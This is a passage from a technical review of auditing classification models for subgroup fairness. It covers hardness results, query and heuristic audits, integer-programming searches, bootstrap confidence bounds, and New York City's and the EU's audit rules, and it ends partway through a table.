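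Even complete access to a model, including full control over x′, does not always make it auditable. Suppose that among real applicants x′ equals (s·x + z) mod T, as in continuous LWE, and the lender accepts anyone whose x′ is at most T/2. An auditor could learn this rule from a few queries or by reading the code. But the lender's treatment of groups defined by x depends on how x and x′ occur together in the population, where each pair is a continuous LWE sample. If LWE is hard, no efficient auditor can distinguish this population from one in which x′ is unrelated to x and every halfspace has zero unfairness. Queries to the model cannot resolve this because they don't reveal what x′ an invented person would have had. A real feature is unlikely to have this exact form.

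Query audits also depend on the provider answering honestly. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) analyses how a provider can manipulate a black-box audit that compares two groups. The queries used to find the bands describe the same applicant repeatedly with one attribute changed slightly, so a provider could easily recognise them and answer them with a different model.

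### Certifying fairness with queries

As with samples alone, a result of "fair" from the query learner is valid only if the attributes are Gaussian. A testable learner avoids this dependence because it must check the data and return no result if they fail the check.

Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, proved that requiring a learner to check its assumption about the population removes most of the benefit of queries. If a learner that makes this check (a testable learner) runs in time t with queries, some learner that uses only random examples from the same known distribution runs in time polynomial in t. For example, with queries and a guaranteed uniform population, learning rules that depend on only k of n yes/no attributes takes time poly(n) × 2^(O(k)). If the learner must also check the population, it needs time n^(Ω(k)), assuming that sparse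 parities with noise are hard to learn. For n = 100 and k = 5, ignoring constants and polynomial factors, the two expressions are 32 and 10 billion.

An example based on their proof shows why queries don't make it easier to certify fairness. Suppose a model decides on each possible applicant by a single coin flip and never changes its answer. Querying it reveals no pattern in its decisions. Suppose also that the people who actually apply are exactly those whose coin flips agree with some hidden rule. The rule then predicts every decision in the population, but only the sample contains any evidence of it. To certify fairness, the auditor must rule out this possibility from the sample, which is as hard as it was without queries.

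The theorem covers finite sets of possible people, such as those described by yes/no attributes. Attributes recorded to a fixed number of decimal places also form a finite set, so the argument should extend to finely rounded Gaussian data.

### Bounds on the number of queries

A separate line of research studies how many queries an audit needs, rather than how long it must compute. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) considers an auditor estimating the difference in acceptance rates between two listed groups to within ε. The auditor knows the population and knows that the model belongs to some class, such as the linear classifiers. Random sampling takes on the order of 1/ε² queries. If the model is a homogeneous linear classifier in d dimensions and the data are well behaved, the auditor can instead learn the model with about d log(1/ε) queries. For ε = 0.01 and d = 18, ignoring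 constants, that is 83 queries instead of 10,000.

Yan and Zhang also considered a company that changes its model after the audit while keeping every answer it gave. Suppose one group has 2/ε² members, the auditor queries half of them at random, and the model class allows any pattern of decisions on the group. The company could then change its decisions on the other half and shift the disparity by up to 1/2. A manipulation-proof audit continues until all models in the class that are consistent with the answers have nearly the same disparity. Yan and Zhang give a deterministic algorithm that uses the fewest queries in the worst case, but choosing each query is computationally intractable. Their randomised alternative uses nearly as few queries if it has access to solvers for certain learning problems.

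These audits test a linear model on a list of groups, whereas a halfspace audit tests an arbitrary model on groups defined by linear classifiers. If the model is itself a halfspace over the protected attributes, the halfspace audit is trivial, because the auditor can learn the model and so find the group of people it accepts. That group is a halfspace with the largest unfairness possible at the model's acceptance rate.

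In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) object that manipulation-proof audits leave a company almost no room to update its model, because the queries nearly determine the whole model. In their framework, the owner supplies randomly chosen, labelled examples and declares a class of possible new models. The auditor estimates the current disparity and finds either one or all of the models in the class that preserve it. Both tasks are possible for every finite class, but not for every class of infinite VC dimension. For infinite classes, a new quantity called the SP dimension determines how many examples the auditor needs to find one such model. The algorithm relies on a solver for the underlying optimisation problem, so the theorems do not bound the computing time. In experiments on real data sets, the method estimated the disparity well for several kinds of model.

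In September the same researchers turned to queries in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026). They divide the population into k separate groups by one protected attribute and measure the largest difference in acceptance rates between any two. Their auditor, ALeBi, chooses people from a pool and asks for comparisons between groups. The number of queries depends on two measures of complexity, the inter-group star number and the Daniely–Shwartz dimension. If both equal 25, with ε = 0.02 and a failure probability of 5 percent, the lower bound is about 24 queries and the upper bound is at most about 1,500, ignoring constants.

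A robust version of ALeBi allows for an owner who corrupts answers to hide a disparity. If the chance of corruption stays below one half, it needs a similar number of queries to the original, plus terms that depend on the corruption level. In the experiments, the estimates were accurate even though several different models remained consistent with the answers, so the audit did not force the owner to reveal the whole model.

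| Work | What the bound counts | Groups covered |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and Zhang | queries | two listed groups |
| Ajarra and Basu, January 2026 | labelled random examples | groups defined by a listed attribute |
| Ajarra and Basu, September 2026 | comparison queries | k separate groups from one attribute |

These bounds are consistent with the hardness theorems, which concern the time needed to find the worst halfspace rather than the amount of data.

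### Proofs supplied by the developer

A developer with more computing power might do the search and then convince the auditor of the result. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover answers a series of random challenges, and a weaker verifier accepts a false claim only with small probability. Goldwasser and colleagues applied the idea to learning in 2021. Their verifier checks whether a model's error is close to the lowest in a class, and Yan and Zhang report that this takes fewer resources than learning for some classes but just as many for others. If a developer could prove in this way that no halfspace predicts a balanced model's decisions with an error below 49 percent, the worst unfairness would be at most 0.005.

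A general theorem guarantees that an interactive proof exists for halfspace groups. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that an efficient verifier can check any claim that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. This includes the claim "no halfspace scores above 0.02 on these 45,000 records", because a computer can try the halfspaces one at a time and reuse the same memory. If the auditor chose the records at random, the proof also bounds disparities in the population. But the theorem does not make the prover's work practical, because there are far too many halfspaces to try.

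A developer can make the proof much shorter by disclosing how the model works. Suppose the attributes are Gaussian and a lender states that its decisions depend on only two weighted sums of them. The auditor can test this by choosing a random applicant, redrawing the applicant's attributes while holding the two sums fixed, and comparing the model's decisions before and after. If 300 such pairs all agree, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of disagreement is below 1 percent.

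The auditor then needs to search only halfspaces defined by the two sums, and checking 180 directions at one-degree intervals finds a disparity within about 0.0015 of the largest among them. Any other halfspace behaves like a mixture of these once the auditor averages over the irrelevant attributes, and a mixture cannot have a larger disparity than its worst member. Disagreement on 1 percent of pairs could add at most another 0.005 of undetected unfairness. This proof requires honest answers and an auditor who controls every input, and it becomes impractical as the number of weighted sums grows.

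## Heuristic audits and what their results show

Experiments on subgroup fairness have mostly relied on heuristics, which are fast and often work but are not guaranteed to find the worst-treated group. Auditors can use fresh data to check any disparity a heuristic finds, but if it finds none, the model may still be unfair to a group the heuristic missed.

### Linear regression as an auditor

Kearns and colleagues search for unfair halfspaces with ordinary linear regression. Their audit of false positives has four steps:

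- Keep only the people whose true outcome is negative, and compute the model's false positive rate.
- Subtract this rate from the model's decision on each of these people, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection.
- Fit a weighted sum of the protected attributes, plus a constant, to these differences by least squares.
- Report everyone whose fitted value is above zero as the group, and measure the group's unfairness.

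With 18 attributes, the fit requires solving only 19 linear equations. A second run with the signs reversed returns the complement of the first halfspace, which has the same unfairness, so each audit examines a single halfspace. The halfspace's boundary always passes through the average person because the differences average zero.

This method fails on the gerrymandering example. Neither race nor gender correlates with the decisions, so both weights are zero and the regression finds no unfair group, although Black women have an unfairness of 1/8. In a finite sample, chance makes one weight larger than the other, so the reported group is usually a whole race or a whole gender, with almost no disparity. Adding the product of the two attributes would let the regression detect the pattern. With 18 attributes there are 153 such products, and the experiments below did not include them.

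### The Communities and Crime experiment

Kearns and colleagues first tested their training algorithm on the Communities and Crime data set, in which each of the 1,994 records describes a U.S. community rather than a person. The model uses 122 features to predict whether a community is among the 30 percent with the most violent crime, so always predicting "no" gives an error rate of 30 percent. The 18 protected attributes include each racial group's share of residents, income per head by race, and the racial composition of the police force. A false positive is a community wrongly labeled as high-crime.

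The experiment used a simpler version of the game between Learner and Auditor, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past moves. Both players used regression. Theory guarantees convergence only in the limit, and only if both players solve their problems exactly. In practice, most runs had roughly settled after 8,000 rounds.

Kearns and colleagues obtained a range of models by varying the tolerance γ. The most accurate had an error of about 12 percent and an unfairness of 0.025. The model at the other extreme had an error of about 21 percent, and the Auditor found no unfairness in it.

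They measured everything on the training records, treating the data set as the whole population. Sampling error alone can produce small disparities in these records. About 1,400 communities have negative outcomes. If false positives occurred at a rate of 10 percent and were unrelated to the 18 attributes, the regression would still yield an unfairness of about 0.01. The initial 0.025 is well above that level, but values near zero provide little information about new communities.

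### Four data sets

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) extended the experiment to three more data sets in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*. They also tested whether fairness on single attributes produces subgroup fairness, by training models with an algorithm by Agarwal and colleagues that equalises false positive rates only across groups defined by one attribute, such as men and women.

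| Data set | Records | Protected attributes | Did subgroup training settle? | Was single-attribute fairness enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | yes | no |
| Law School (passing the bar exam) | 2,053 | 4 | yes | nearly |
| Adult (income of $50,000 or more) | 2,021 | 3 | no | no |
| Student (course performance) | 396 | 5 | less cleanly | no |

On the Communities and Crime dataset, subgroup training cut unfairness from 0.026 to below 0.005, while the error rose from 12 to 16 percent. An unfairness of 0.026 could mean a 26-point gap in false positive rates for a group whose members with negative outcomes make up 10 percent of the data. On the Student dataset, subgroup training removed all detected unfairness and added about 2 percentage points of error. Single-attribute training never brought unfairness below 0.002 and added more than 3 points of error.

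The heuristics had visible failures. On Adult, the error was still oscillating after about 180,000 rounds. On some data sets, a few models trained only for single-attribute fairness were slightly better in both accuracy and measured subgroup fairness than any model found by subgroup training. Kearns and colleagues note that this could not happen if the algorithms solved their problems exactly, and they attribute it to the regression heuristic.

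They also acknowledge that their Auditor gives only a lower bound on the true unfairness, so models could look fairer than they are. To check for this, they reran the Communities and Crime experiment with two protected attributes, the percentages of white and Black residents, and measured the unfairness of 400 halfspaces on a grid in every round. At the start, the highest value was 0.028 and 61 percent were above 0.02. After about 1,300 rounds of training against the regression, all 400 were below 0.0028.

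That is good evidence that the regression worked in this case. But the grid covered only thresholds of zero, and many of its points described the same halfspace, because doubling both weights doesn't change the halfspace. Two attributes also define far fewer subgroups than 18 do, which makes a disparity easier to find.

### Integer programming

Integer programming allows a more rigorous check. To search over conjunctions of conditions such as "female", the auditor gives the solver one yes/no variable per condition and constraints that determine each person's group membership from the chosen conditions. The solver fixes variables one at a time, which divides the problem into branches. For each branch, it computes an upper limit on the disparity by letting the remaining variables take fractional values, and it discards the branch if that limit is below the largest disparity found so far. When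 no branches remain, the group with the largest disparity found is the worst in the class.

In 2025 Němeček and colleagues tried this on ten sets of U.S. census data with 3 to 14 protected attributes and about 10,000 to 380,000 records. The number of possible groups ranged from about 1,200 to more than 5 billion. They ran the solver 250 times, using five sample sizes and five random seeds for each data set, and it failed to finish within ten minutes in only 13 runs. Two heuristic rule learners, Ripper and BRCG-light, gave estimates that varied widely, even between runs on the same complete data.

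They measure the gap between a group's share of the accepted people and its share of the rejected people. When the model accepts half of all people, this gap is four times the group's unfairness. They also bound the sampling error. With 18 yes/no attributes, 100,000 accepted people and 100,000 rejected people, the true maximum gap exceeds the measured one by at most 0.056, with 90 percent confidence. For a model that accepts half, that is 0.014 in units of unfairness. A completed search can therefore put an upper limit on the disparity for every conjunction of attributes, in the population as well as the sample.

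Halfspaces are harder for the solver than conjunctions because they need a yes/no variable for each person, or at least for each distinct combination of attributes, rather than one for each condition. In January 2026 Němeček and colleagues compared the solver with GerryFair, the published code of Kearns and colleagues, on five census data sets. They drew 50,000 records at a time and audited the recorded outcomes as if a model had produced them. The solver started from the group found by GerryFair or by logistic regression and had 10,000 seconds to improve on it.

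The solver consistently found halfspaces with notably higher unfairness than GerryFair's. It ran out of time before proving that its groups were the worst, so GerryFair may have missed even more unfairness than the comparison shows. Němeček and colleagues conclude that GerryFair might label a model fair when an auditor could prove it unfair. On the complete data sets, the solver typically came close to its final value within ten minutes, but it took 1.3 hours to overtake GerryFair on the largest, which has about 379,000 people.

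They also trained models with each method. On data about public health insurance, the model that GerryFair trained to a tolerance of 0.01 exceeded that tolerance on its training records, for a group defined by a conjunction. GerryFair is supposed to protect every group defined by a halfspace, which includes every group defined by a conjunction. Either the regression missed the group or the training had not converged. The models trained with the solver met the tolerance on their training records but often exceeded it on new data, mostly by less than half the tolerance.

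The more severe disparity may be harder to act on. In data on commuting times, the worst conjunction was white women, while the solver's halfspace was defined by a weighted sum of 18 attributes.

### Can a solver certify fairness?

Němeček and colleagues describe their conjunction results as proven optimal, and *humancompatible.detect* (2025), a Python toolkit that packages the method for practitioners, calls its output "provably optimal". Both claims rely on the solver's report that it has finished, so they are open to Hsu and colleagues' objection that rounding errors and unsound shortcuts in solvers can hide an unfair group.

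For conjunctions, an auditor can often answer the objection by checking every group. The health insurance data have 138,554 records and about 56 million conjunctions, so a full check requires about 8 trillion membership tests. At a billion tests per second, that takes a little over two hours. The full check needs only counting, so rounding errors cannot affect it. With 5 billion conjunctions it would take days or weeks, but an auditor could divide the work between machines.

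No comparable check exists for halfspaces over many attributes, and rounding matters more there because the weights can be any real numbers. In a small example of this from the 2026 experiments, Němeček and colleagues started the solver from GerryFair's group only when that group was numerically stable enough for the solver to use. Certificates of unfairness don't have this problem, because an auditor can recompute a named group's disparity directly from the records.

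### Tree-based search at Meta

The largest reported use of a heuristic subgroup search is for calibration. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that corrects an existing model's predictions. Meta uses it on hundreds of models. Users list the features to protect but do not have to define groups.

MCGrad searches with gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method in which each small tree corrects errors left by the previous ones. The trees take the model's prediction as an extra feature, so a tree can isolate a region such as "under 30, and predicted probability above 0.8" and adjust the predictions there. Adjusting one region can worsen calibration in another, so MCGrad repeats the process on the corrected predictions until another round no longer improves predictions on held-out data.

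Each tree has at most five leaves by default, so it can combine at most four conditions, although the sum of many trees can describe more complex patterns. The algorithm grows each tree greedily, making the split that gives the largest immediate improvement. If outcomes followed the gerrymandering pattern and the model predicted 1/2 for everyone, a first split on race or gender would bring no improvement. Chance differences in a sample may still lead to such a split, and the second split would then reveal the pattern.

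Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public data sets, starting from logistic regression. They measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group, first over a long, automatically generated list and then over a short list of groups chosen in advance. The table shows the average reduction.

| Method | Generated groups | Groups chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
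| DFMC, a tree-based method that needs a list of groups | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression, which ignores groups | 9.6% | 16% |
| Algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | 1.4% | 36% |

MCGrad was the best method on 10 of the 11 data sets for the generated groups, but on only 5 for the groups chosen in advance. So when the groups that matter are known, giving the algorithm a list of them can work as well as an open-ended search.

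These results differ from an earlier finding by Hansen and colleagues. According to *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), their 2024 study found that ordinary calibration methods such as isotonic regression sometimes gave better multicalibration than setting data aside for a separate correction. Tax and colleagues used the same predefined groups as the 2024 study, but isotonic regression ranked last.

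In live tests at Meta, MCGrad outperformed Platt scaling, a standard calibration method, on 24 of 27 models. On another platform, it reduced overall calibration error for 86 percent of 120 models. The error rose by 7.6 percent or more for at least a tenth of those models, and Tax and colleagues traced most of the degradations they investigated to mistakes in how engineers had specified the training and test data. These figures measure overall performance, so they do not show how much calibration improved within particular groups. MCGrad stops when its trees yield no further useful correction, but a miscalibrated halfspace may remain.

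### Confidence statements over many groups

The methods so far look for the largest disparity, and the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, give confidence bounds that hold for every group in a collection at once. They use the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by drawing new samples from the original records:

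- Draw n records at random from the n available, allowing repeats.
- For each group, compute how far its disparity in the new sample differs from its disparity in the original, scaled to allow for the group's size.
- Record the largest of these differences over all groups.
- Repeat many times, and find the value that the largest difference exceeds in only 5 percent of the samples.
- Use this value to set a margin of error for each group.

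In large samples, there is a 95 percent probability that all the margins are correct at once. An auditor can then certify every group whose disparity stays within the tolerance after allowing for the margin. For groups above a chosen size, such as 1 percent of the population, the margin shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of members, as it would in an audit of a single group.

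Cherian and Candès use a less strict standard for flagging unfair groups, which limits the expected proportion of false flags. They chose it because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a false certificate. They applied it to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people and 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. The audit flagged groups whose false positive rate appeared to be more than 5 percentage points above average, with at most 10 percent of flags expected to be wrong.

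The theory also covers infinite collections, including halfspaces, but the third step then requires finding the largest difference over all halfspaces. This is the same kind of search as an audit, and 1,000 bootstrap samples require 1,000 searches. A heuristic may miss the largest difference, which would make the margins too narrow and the stated 95 percent confidence wrong.

An auditor can confirm that one group is treated unfairly by splitting the data. With 45,000 records, the auditor can run a heuristic search on one half and test the group it finds on the other. The standard error of the measured unfairness is then at most 0.0017, so any value above 0.005 is at least three standard errors from zero. To show that every halfspace is treated fairly, the auditor must find the largest measured disparity and add a margin for sampling error. The VC dimension bound gives a margin that holds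 for every halfspace without any search, but finding the largest disparity still requires one.

Work from 2026 continues to treat disparities as uncertain estimates. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary sampling variation can reverse a fairness verdict. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) presents a test that adapts to group size, because fixed thresholds ignore the larger sampling error in small intersectional groups. Such tests help auditors assess a disparity once they have specified the group.

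### Does success in practice answer the hardness results?

The experiments support part of the argument by Kearns and colleagues that heuristics can succeed at audits that are hard in the worst case. Audits using regression revealed substantial disparities in real data, and training to reduce those disparities also reduced accuracy moderately. The check with two attributes revealed no large disparities beyond those already found with regression. Nobody has shown that real populations resemble the ones in the hardness proofs.

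But most of the evidence that the corrected models are fair comes from the same heuristic that guided their training. Training against a regression auditor removes the disparities that regression can detect but does not target the others. A low score from that auditor is therefore weaker evidence of fairness than the same score for a model trained without it. Auditing with a different method, as Němeček and colleagues did with integer programming, gives a more independent test.

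Even on Gaussian data, regression can miss an unfairness of up to 0.13, while the disparities in the Communities and Crime experiment were below 0.03. A regression audit that finds nothing therefore cannot guarantee that a model meets a tolerance of 0.01 or 0.005, and confidence in the result has to come from knowledge of the model. Regression assumes that acceptance rises or falls with a linear score, and an auditor should check that assumption if the model can respond to combinations of attributes, as boosted trees and neural networks do.

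None of these studies planted disparities of known size in realistic data and counted how often each heuristic found them. The 2026 comparison comes closest. It shows that regression missed worse-treated halfspaces in real census data, but not how often regression misses disparities above a given tolerance. A planted test would be simple to run. An auditor could take real applicants' attributes, choose a halfspace at random, and generate decisions that treat the people in it unfairly in various ways, including patterns with no linear trend. The test would measure how often each heuristic reports "no unfair group found" when there is one, though only for the patterns tested.

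## What the limits mean for audits of deployed models

An auditor under New York City's hiring law computes about two dozen selection rates, which takes one pass through the records. The hardness theorems do not apply, because the auditor only checks a short list of groups and does not have to search for one with a disparity. However, such an audit can miss a disparity in any group outside the list.

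### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. The auditor computes each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest rate of any group in the same table. The three tables cover two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the fourteen combinations of the two, for a total of 23 groups. Kearns and colleagues point out that the time needed to check listed groups is proportional to their number, because each group requires only one estimated average.

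The table of combinations reveals the bias in the standard gerrymandering example because Black women have an impact ratio of zero. But suppose a model accepts only older Black applicants and younger white ones. If half of each race is older and age is unrelated to sex, every impact ratio is 1. The audit misses this disparity because it covers only race and sex, which *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, calls a narrow set of protected classes.

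The rule includes a worked example with 2,571 applicants, of whom the tool selects 47.5 percent. Every ratio for a single sex or race is at least 0.84. The lowest ratio for a combination is 0.789, for Native American women, but there are only 17 of them and the tool selected 7. One more selection would have raised their ratio to 0.90. (The race table also contains an error. It lists 408 Hispanic applicants with 204 selected, while the table of combinations has 395 with 172 selected. The second pair of figures lowers the Hispanic ratio from 0.97 to 0.84.)

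Sex and race divide the applicants into only fourteen types, so an auditor can go beyond the list and find the worst of all 16,384 groups that these types can form. A group's covariance with selection is the sum of its types' contributions, so the worst group consists of every type with an above-average selection rate. Here that group is white people and Asian men. It is a halfspace, because it contains exactly the people who get more than 1.5 points when being white counts for 2 points, being Asian for 1 and being male for 1. The tool selected 51.8 percent of this group and 44.3 percent of everyone else, so the group's size-weighted unfairness is 0.0185. If selection were unrelated to race and sex, the worst group's size-weighted unfairness would still be about 0.013 on average by chance.

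For tools that score candidates, the rule requires auditors to count how many people in each group score above the median. About half of all candidates therefore count as accepted, and unfairness and prediction accuracy are most simply related in this case. But an employer that interviews only the top tenth learns little from this audit, because two groups can be equally represented above the median and very unequally represented near the top.

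The rule's example of a scoring tool has 168 applicants, in groups of 4 to 20 people. Ten of the fourteen combinations have an impact ratio below 0.8. Yet the groups with above-average rates together have just eight more people above the median than they would if all groups had the same rate, and chance alone would produce an excess of about nine. Unlike size-weighted unfairness, an impact ratio does not reduce the effect of noise in small groups.

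To limit this problem, New York's rule lets auditors leave a group out of the ratio calculation if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but they must justify the exclusion and report the group's size and selection rate. Black women fell below that limit at General Motors' St. Louis plant, so an auditor applying the rule to the 1974 layoff could have left out their ratio.

### What the published audits contain

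In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find from the first sixteen months of Local Law 144. In 53 percent of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8, which U.S. agencies generally regard as evidence of adverse impact under a guideline called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so an employer can publish such a result and keep using the tool.

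According to Gerchick and colleagues, *Null Compliance* examined an earlier sample of 13 audit reports and found that 96 percent of their ratios exceeded 0.8. This is compatible with the later sample's figure because each audit contains many ratios. If each of 23 ratios independently had a 4 percent chance of falling below 0.8, 61 percent of audits would include at least one that did.

The data behind the ratios are often a larger problem than the choice of groups. Some auditors used invented test data, and in at least one case they generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Those scores are unrelated to race and sex, so nothing can be learned about the tool from the audit. The law also lets employers pool their records. Suppose one employer's tool selects 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women, and another's does the reverse. If both employers have the same number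 of applicants, half of them men and half women, the pooled ratio is 1, although each employer's ratio is 0.67.

In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues computed how much the ratios could change if all these applicants belonged to one group. In that extreme case, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8, but if these applicants resembled the others demographically, 28 percent would be.

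Missing records also limit an audit of size-weighted unfairness, and more computing power cannot reduce the uncertainty they cause. The city's first worked example leaves out 250 people of unknown race or sex, 9 percent of everyone the tool assessed. If the tool selected them at the usual rate, and all of them it selected belonged to a group but none of those it rejected did, they would add about 0.022 to the group's unfairness, more than the 0.0185 measured for the worst group.

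Gerchick and colleagues found published audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. Employers have wide latitude to decide whether New York City's Local Law 144 covers their tools, so this figure does not show how many break the law. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17.

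### Federal, state and European rules

The four-fifths rule comes from federal guidelines on employee selection and is not the legal test for discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has called it "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick and colleagues note. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act allows claims against employment practices that have an unjustified disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such claims low priority, but it did not repeal the statute, so workers kept the right to sue.

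California and Illinois have added their own rules, but these don't specify which combinations of attributes an auditor should search. California's employment regulations of October 2025 make an employer's anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes.

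The EU AI Act is broader and less specific. Article 10 covers the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring and credit scoring. Under the provisions quoted in Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, providers must examine this data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The provisions don't specify a statistic, a threshold or a list of groups.

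A provider could meet such a duty with a short list or a very long one. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights names more than a dozen grounds of discrimination. An auditor who recorded 15 of them as yes/no attributes would have about 14 million conjunctions to check. A computer can count the members of each, but many would have too few to assess.

The auditor would also need sensitive data about each person. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lets providers process data such as ethnicity, religion and health to detect and correct bias, but only where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to other AI systems, but does not require them to look for bias. A search over many attributes needs more of this data than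 a check of a few groups, and may be harder to justify as strictly necessary. The regulation also forbids providers from transferring the data to other parties or giving them access to it, which could make it hard for an outside auditor to repeat the search.

The amendment postponed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Technical standards could eventually specify how to examine data for bias. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

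### Hidden disparities and the four-fifths rule

To compare the theorems with the four-fifths rule, suppose that a model accepts half of all people and that a disfavoured group makes up half the population. If the group's unfairness is u, the model accepts a share 1/2 − 2u of its members and 1/2 + 2u of everyone else, so the impact ratio is

(1 − 4u)/(1 + 4u).

| Case | Acceptance rates | Unfairness | Impact ratio |
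|---|---|---|---|
| Banded lender with T = 0.3 | 53% and 47% | 0.015 | 0.89 |
| Limit of the four-fifths rule | 55.6% and 44.4% | 0.028 | 0.80 |
| Near-maximal disparity on arbitrary data | 99% and 1% | 0.245 | 0.01 |

The banded lender would pass the four-fifths rule even if the auditor knew the hidden group. On Gaussian data, the hidden disparity shrinks as the number of attributes grows and eventually falls below the limit of 0.028. But on arbitrary data, an efficient auditor can miss a disparity that would violate any plausible threshold.

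Ratios are more sensitive when acceptance is rare. Suppose the banded lender accepts only the first 5 percent of each period instead of the first half. It then accepts about 5.6 percent of people with positive scores and 4.4 percent of the others, a ratio just under 0.8, but the unfairness is only 0.003. The hardness argument still applies, because without the secret direction these decisions look like random acceptances at a rate of 5 percent. As the bands narrow, this ratio also approaches 1.

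A model can violate the four-fifths rule for a small group even when its unfairness is low. If a model accepts half of all people, the ratio of a disfavoured group's acceptance rate to everyone else's falls below 0.8 once unfairness exceeds 0.028 for a group that is half the population, 0.009 for a tenth, and 0.002 for a fiftieth. An audit that certifies every halfspace to within 0.02 therefore provides little information about impact ratios in small groups.

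### When an auditor can check every halfspace

Most legally required audits resemble neither hard case. They involve few protected attributes, and most of these take only a few values. With two yes/no attributes there are 16 possible groups, and 14 are halfspaces. The exceptions are the two diagonal groups from the gerrymandering example, Black men with white women and Black women with white men. The number of halfspaces grows quickly with the number of attributes, but an auditor can check them all for up to about eight:

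| Yes/no attributes | Types of person | Distinct halfspace groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 14 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,882 |
| 6 | 64 | 15 million |
| 8 | 256 | 18 trillion |
| 9 | 512 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |

The auditor counts the people and acceptances of each type once, then adds up these counts for each halfspace, so the work hardly depends on the number of records. With eight attributes, it takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ additions, or 52 days at a billion per second, and the auditor can divide the job among many processors.

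Continuous attributes such as age and income allow many more boundaries, but an audit is still manageable with two or three such attributes. With two, the auditor can shift and rotate any boundary line until it touches two people, without moving anyone else across it. The auditor therefore only needs to rotate a line around each person in turn and update the score whenever the line passes someone else. With three attributes, the auditor rotates a plane around the line through each pair of people.

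For an error of 0.02, the sample size formula d/ε² gives 5,000 people for two attributes, 7,500 for three and 10,000 for four. At a billion steps per second, the search takes less than a second for two attributes, about 45 minutes for three and more than eight months for four. The formula omits constant factors, which could lengthen these times considerably. If three attributes required five times as many people, the search would take about four days.

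The hardness results matter when an auditor searches dozens of attributes at once. That could happen if the list of protected attributes is long, or if the auditor includes proxies such as postcode, school, work history and spending. It could also happen when a developer tests a model internally, with access to far more features than a legal audit requires.

### Do halfspace groups mean anything?

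A common objection to auditing halfspaces is that the groups correspond to nothing in law or social life. Discrimination law protects people by race, sex and similar characteristics, not by whether a weighted sum of 18 attributes exceeds 0.3. Members of such a group would not know they belonged to it or recognise one another. A company told it had treated them unfairly might not know what to change, and a court might have no category for their claim.

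A halfspace over ordinary features can stand in for a protected group. Suppose half the population belongs to a racial minority, and a linear score based on postcode and school predicts race correctly for 70 percent of people in each half. A lender ignores race but accepts 40 percent of the people whom the score places in the minority and 60 percent of the others. It therefore accepts 46 percent of the actual minority and 54 percent of everyone else. The ratio of these rates is 0.85, so the lender passes an audit by race. For the halfspace of people whom the score places in the minority, the ratio is 0.67. That group is 70 percent minority, and the lender accepts its other members at the same 40 percent rate.

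Halfspaces also describe accumulated disadvantage better than conjunctions do. For example, a model might reject everyone who has at least five of nine independent yes/no disadvantages, each affecting half the population. The rejected people form a halfspace with the maximum possible unfairness, 0.25. No conjunction scores above 0.068, which is the score for the group of everyone with one particular disadvantage. An audit of conjunctions would detect a disparity but greatly understate it, and would not show that the model penalises the total number of disadvantages.

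The objection is strongest for the groups in the hardness proofs. In the banded model, a person just above zero and a person one band higher belong to the same unfairly treated group but receive opposite decisions, so it is hard to see what wrong they have both suffered. An auditor can directly check any group that people can already name, so the groups that only a search can find often have no familiar name.

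A disparity can cause harm even when the affected subgroup has no name. People rejected because of an unusual combination of circumstances still lose the loan or job, and they are less likely to discover why. An auditor can treat an unfair halfspace as a lead, then examine who belongs to it, which features define it, and whether the employer or lender has a good reason for using them. The size-weighted score alone cannot establish that the treatment is unlawful or that it is justified.

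### What an audit report can claim

The evidence behind an audit determines how much its report can claim. The table gives wording that different kinds of audit could support.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | What remains possible |
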